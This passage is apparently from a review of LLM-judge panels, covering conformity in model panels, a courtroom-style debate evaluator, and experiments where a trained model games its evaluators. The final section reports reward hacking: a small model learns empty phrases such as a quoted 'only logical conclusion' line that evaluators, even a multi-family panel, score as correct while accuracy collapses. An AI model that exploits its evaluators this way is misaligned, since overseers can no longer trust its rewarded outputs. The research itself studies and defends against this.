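When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during the discussion (*p* = 0.022). Almost all of the drop came from panels in which most judges started with the true belief. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% (*p* = 0.006) in diverse panels of seven, where each judge was randomly assigned one of five models. In panels of seven copies of one model, accuracy went from 50.9% to 48.1%, a drop that could be due to chance. Increasing the panel from three judges to seven made no significant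 difference under any method tested at both sizes.

Some judges in the uniform panels conformed to the majority's view. In panels of three, 25.1% of judges in the minority changed their answer during discussion, compared with 8.2% of those in the majority. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%.

Conformity alone would not lower average accuracy here, because the majority was wrong about as often as it was right. However, lone correct judges switched to the majority's view more often (25.8%) than lone incorrect judges did (17.7%), even though the correct judges had reported more confidence beforehand. In diverse panels the pattern reversed, although the change was statistically clear only with seven judges. Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong views may have been more persuasive in the uniform panels, or that the models held on to false beliefs more firmly.

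The researchers also describe these results as preliminary. The diverse panels combined different models with different demographic personas, so either could have produced the benefit. They tried only two panel sizes and did not test voting with diverse panels. The panels also received the conflicting instructions about whether to keep an assigned belief, which had complicated the results for single AI judges.

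Laddha and colleagues also had panels of three small judges criticise one another's verdicts for up to five rounds. In every version, the panel was less accurate than its best member had been alone. They suggest that a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" gives the judges little to discuss, so a judge that had been right can adopt another's confident mistake.

### A courtroom with one model in every role

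Another approach is to give the agents different jobs. Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi (2024), in *Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)*, modelled their system on a court. Its task is to choose the better of two answers:

1. Advocates argue for each answer. Either three advocates per answer write arguments at the same time, or one per answer argues over several rounds.
2. A judge scores the arguments for qualities such as relevance and accuracy, and gives feedback.
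3. Jurors read the anonymised transcript separately and vote. Each has a persona, such as a retired ethics professor or a technology entrepreneur.
4. If the vote is tied, the judge's scores decide.

On a test of conversational answers, a single GPT-4-Turbo judge agreed with human preferences 72.5% of the time. The court reached 85.1% with parallel advocates and 86.3% with several rounds, using about three and a half to five and a half times as much text. The researchers also tested the jury's size and its personas separately:

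| Jury | Agreement with people (%) | Same verdict after the answers swap places (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One juror, no persona | 72.5 | 81.7 |
| One juror, persona | 74.8 | 83.2 |
| Five jurors, no personas | 81.3 | 90.1 |
| Five jurors, personas | 85.1 | 94.8 |

One juror without a persona scored the same as a judge that saw no debate, so these figures do not show that the advocates' arguments helped. Most of the gain came from using five jurors, all of them GPT-4-Turbo. Voting among copies of one model evens out random variation, which fits the improvement in consistency, but it does not correct the mistakes they share.

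Personas may not remove those either, because a persona can change which qualities a juror values but does not give the juror new knowledge. On tasks with objective answers, such as mathematics and coding, personas raised agreement by only 0.5 points, compared with 5.7 points on subjective tasks such as writing and ethics. Similarly, when Laddha and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B, one of their best judges, six personas ranging from strict to lenient, its accuracy on quick verdicts varied by only 0.08 points.

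Separating the roles has some benefits. Jurors do not rule on arguments they wrote themselves, the anonymous transcript hides who wrote them, and an auditor can see which argument each juror relied on. But separating the roles doesn't make errors independent if one model plays them all. The advocates may miss an objection for the same reason that the judge and jurors miss it. The transcript also includes the judge's scores and feedback, so a mistake by the judge reaches every juror before the vote. Harrasse and colleagues could reduce the judge's influence by hiding the scores from the jury. They could also reduce shared mistakes by using models from different families, though some may remain.

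### Panels against a model trained to win

None of the panels described so far had to judge a model trained to persuade them. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) ran an experiment closer to this case. They trained a small Qwen model on school mathematics problems and rewarded it when evaluators judged its answer correct. With the model as its own evaluator, accuracy rose above 90%. Much longer training then made accuracy fall sharply while the reward kept rising, and the solutions filled up with empty phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

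The researchers then averaged the scores of four evaluators from different families, one of which was the model in training. The reward became smoother, but accuracy collapsed again because the model found phrases that most of the evaluators scored highly. Similarly, Zhou's strict panel of three model families still accepted 55% of a self-trained model's wrong answers. Neither experiment had a critic that could expose the empty phrases.

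A small amount of ground truth worked better than the extra evaluators. When the model was its own evaluator and saw the correct answers to 10% of the problems, accuracy stayed stable. When it saw 1%, accuracy declined slightly. Rentschler and Roberts did not combine this method with a panel. The method also requires some problems with known answers.

Even independent judges are vulnerable to a model that searches for their mistakes. If three judges each independently accept 10% of wrong answers, a majority accepts 2.8%. A model that writes 100 different wrong answers to one question has about a 94% chance of getting at least one past the majority. Training would then reinforce whatever made that answer succeed.

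Error correlations on ordinary answers therefore don't show whether panels protect debate training. Researchers would have to measure these correlations on debates between trained debaters. They could train debaters against one judge on questions with known answers and save debates from several stages of training. Judges from other model families, and people, would then judge the same debates. If only the original judge made more mistakes as training went on, the debaters would have learned tactics specific to that judge. If the others made the same new mistakes, adding them to a panel would give little protection. In a second run, the researchers would reward debaters based on a panel's majority vote and keep one judge out of the panel to see whether its errors increased too.

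A study of judge panels would have to report how often the majority was wrong, as well as the correlation between the judges' mistakes. Suppose that after training, three judges each accept 90% of wrong answers, independently of one another. Their mistakes have zero correlation, but the majority accepts 97% of the wrong answers.

Such a study should take its correct answers from exact checks, such as program tests or proofs, wherever possible. Afrin and Shihab show that if a second model supplies the answers instead, its random mistakes make the judges' errors look more alike than they are. If the second model shares the judges' blind spots, the study will miss the mistakes those blind spots cause.
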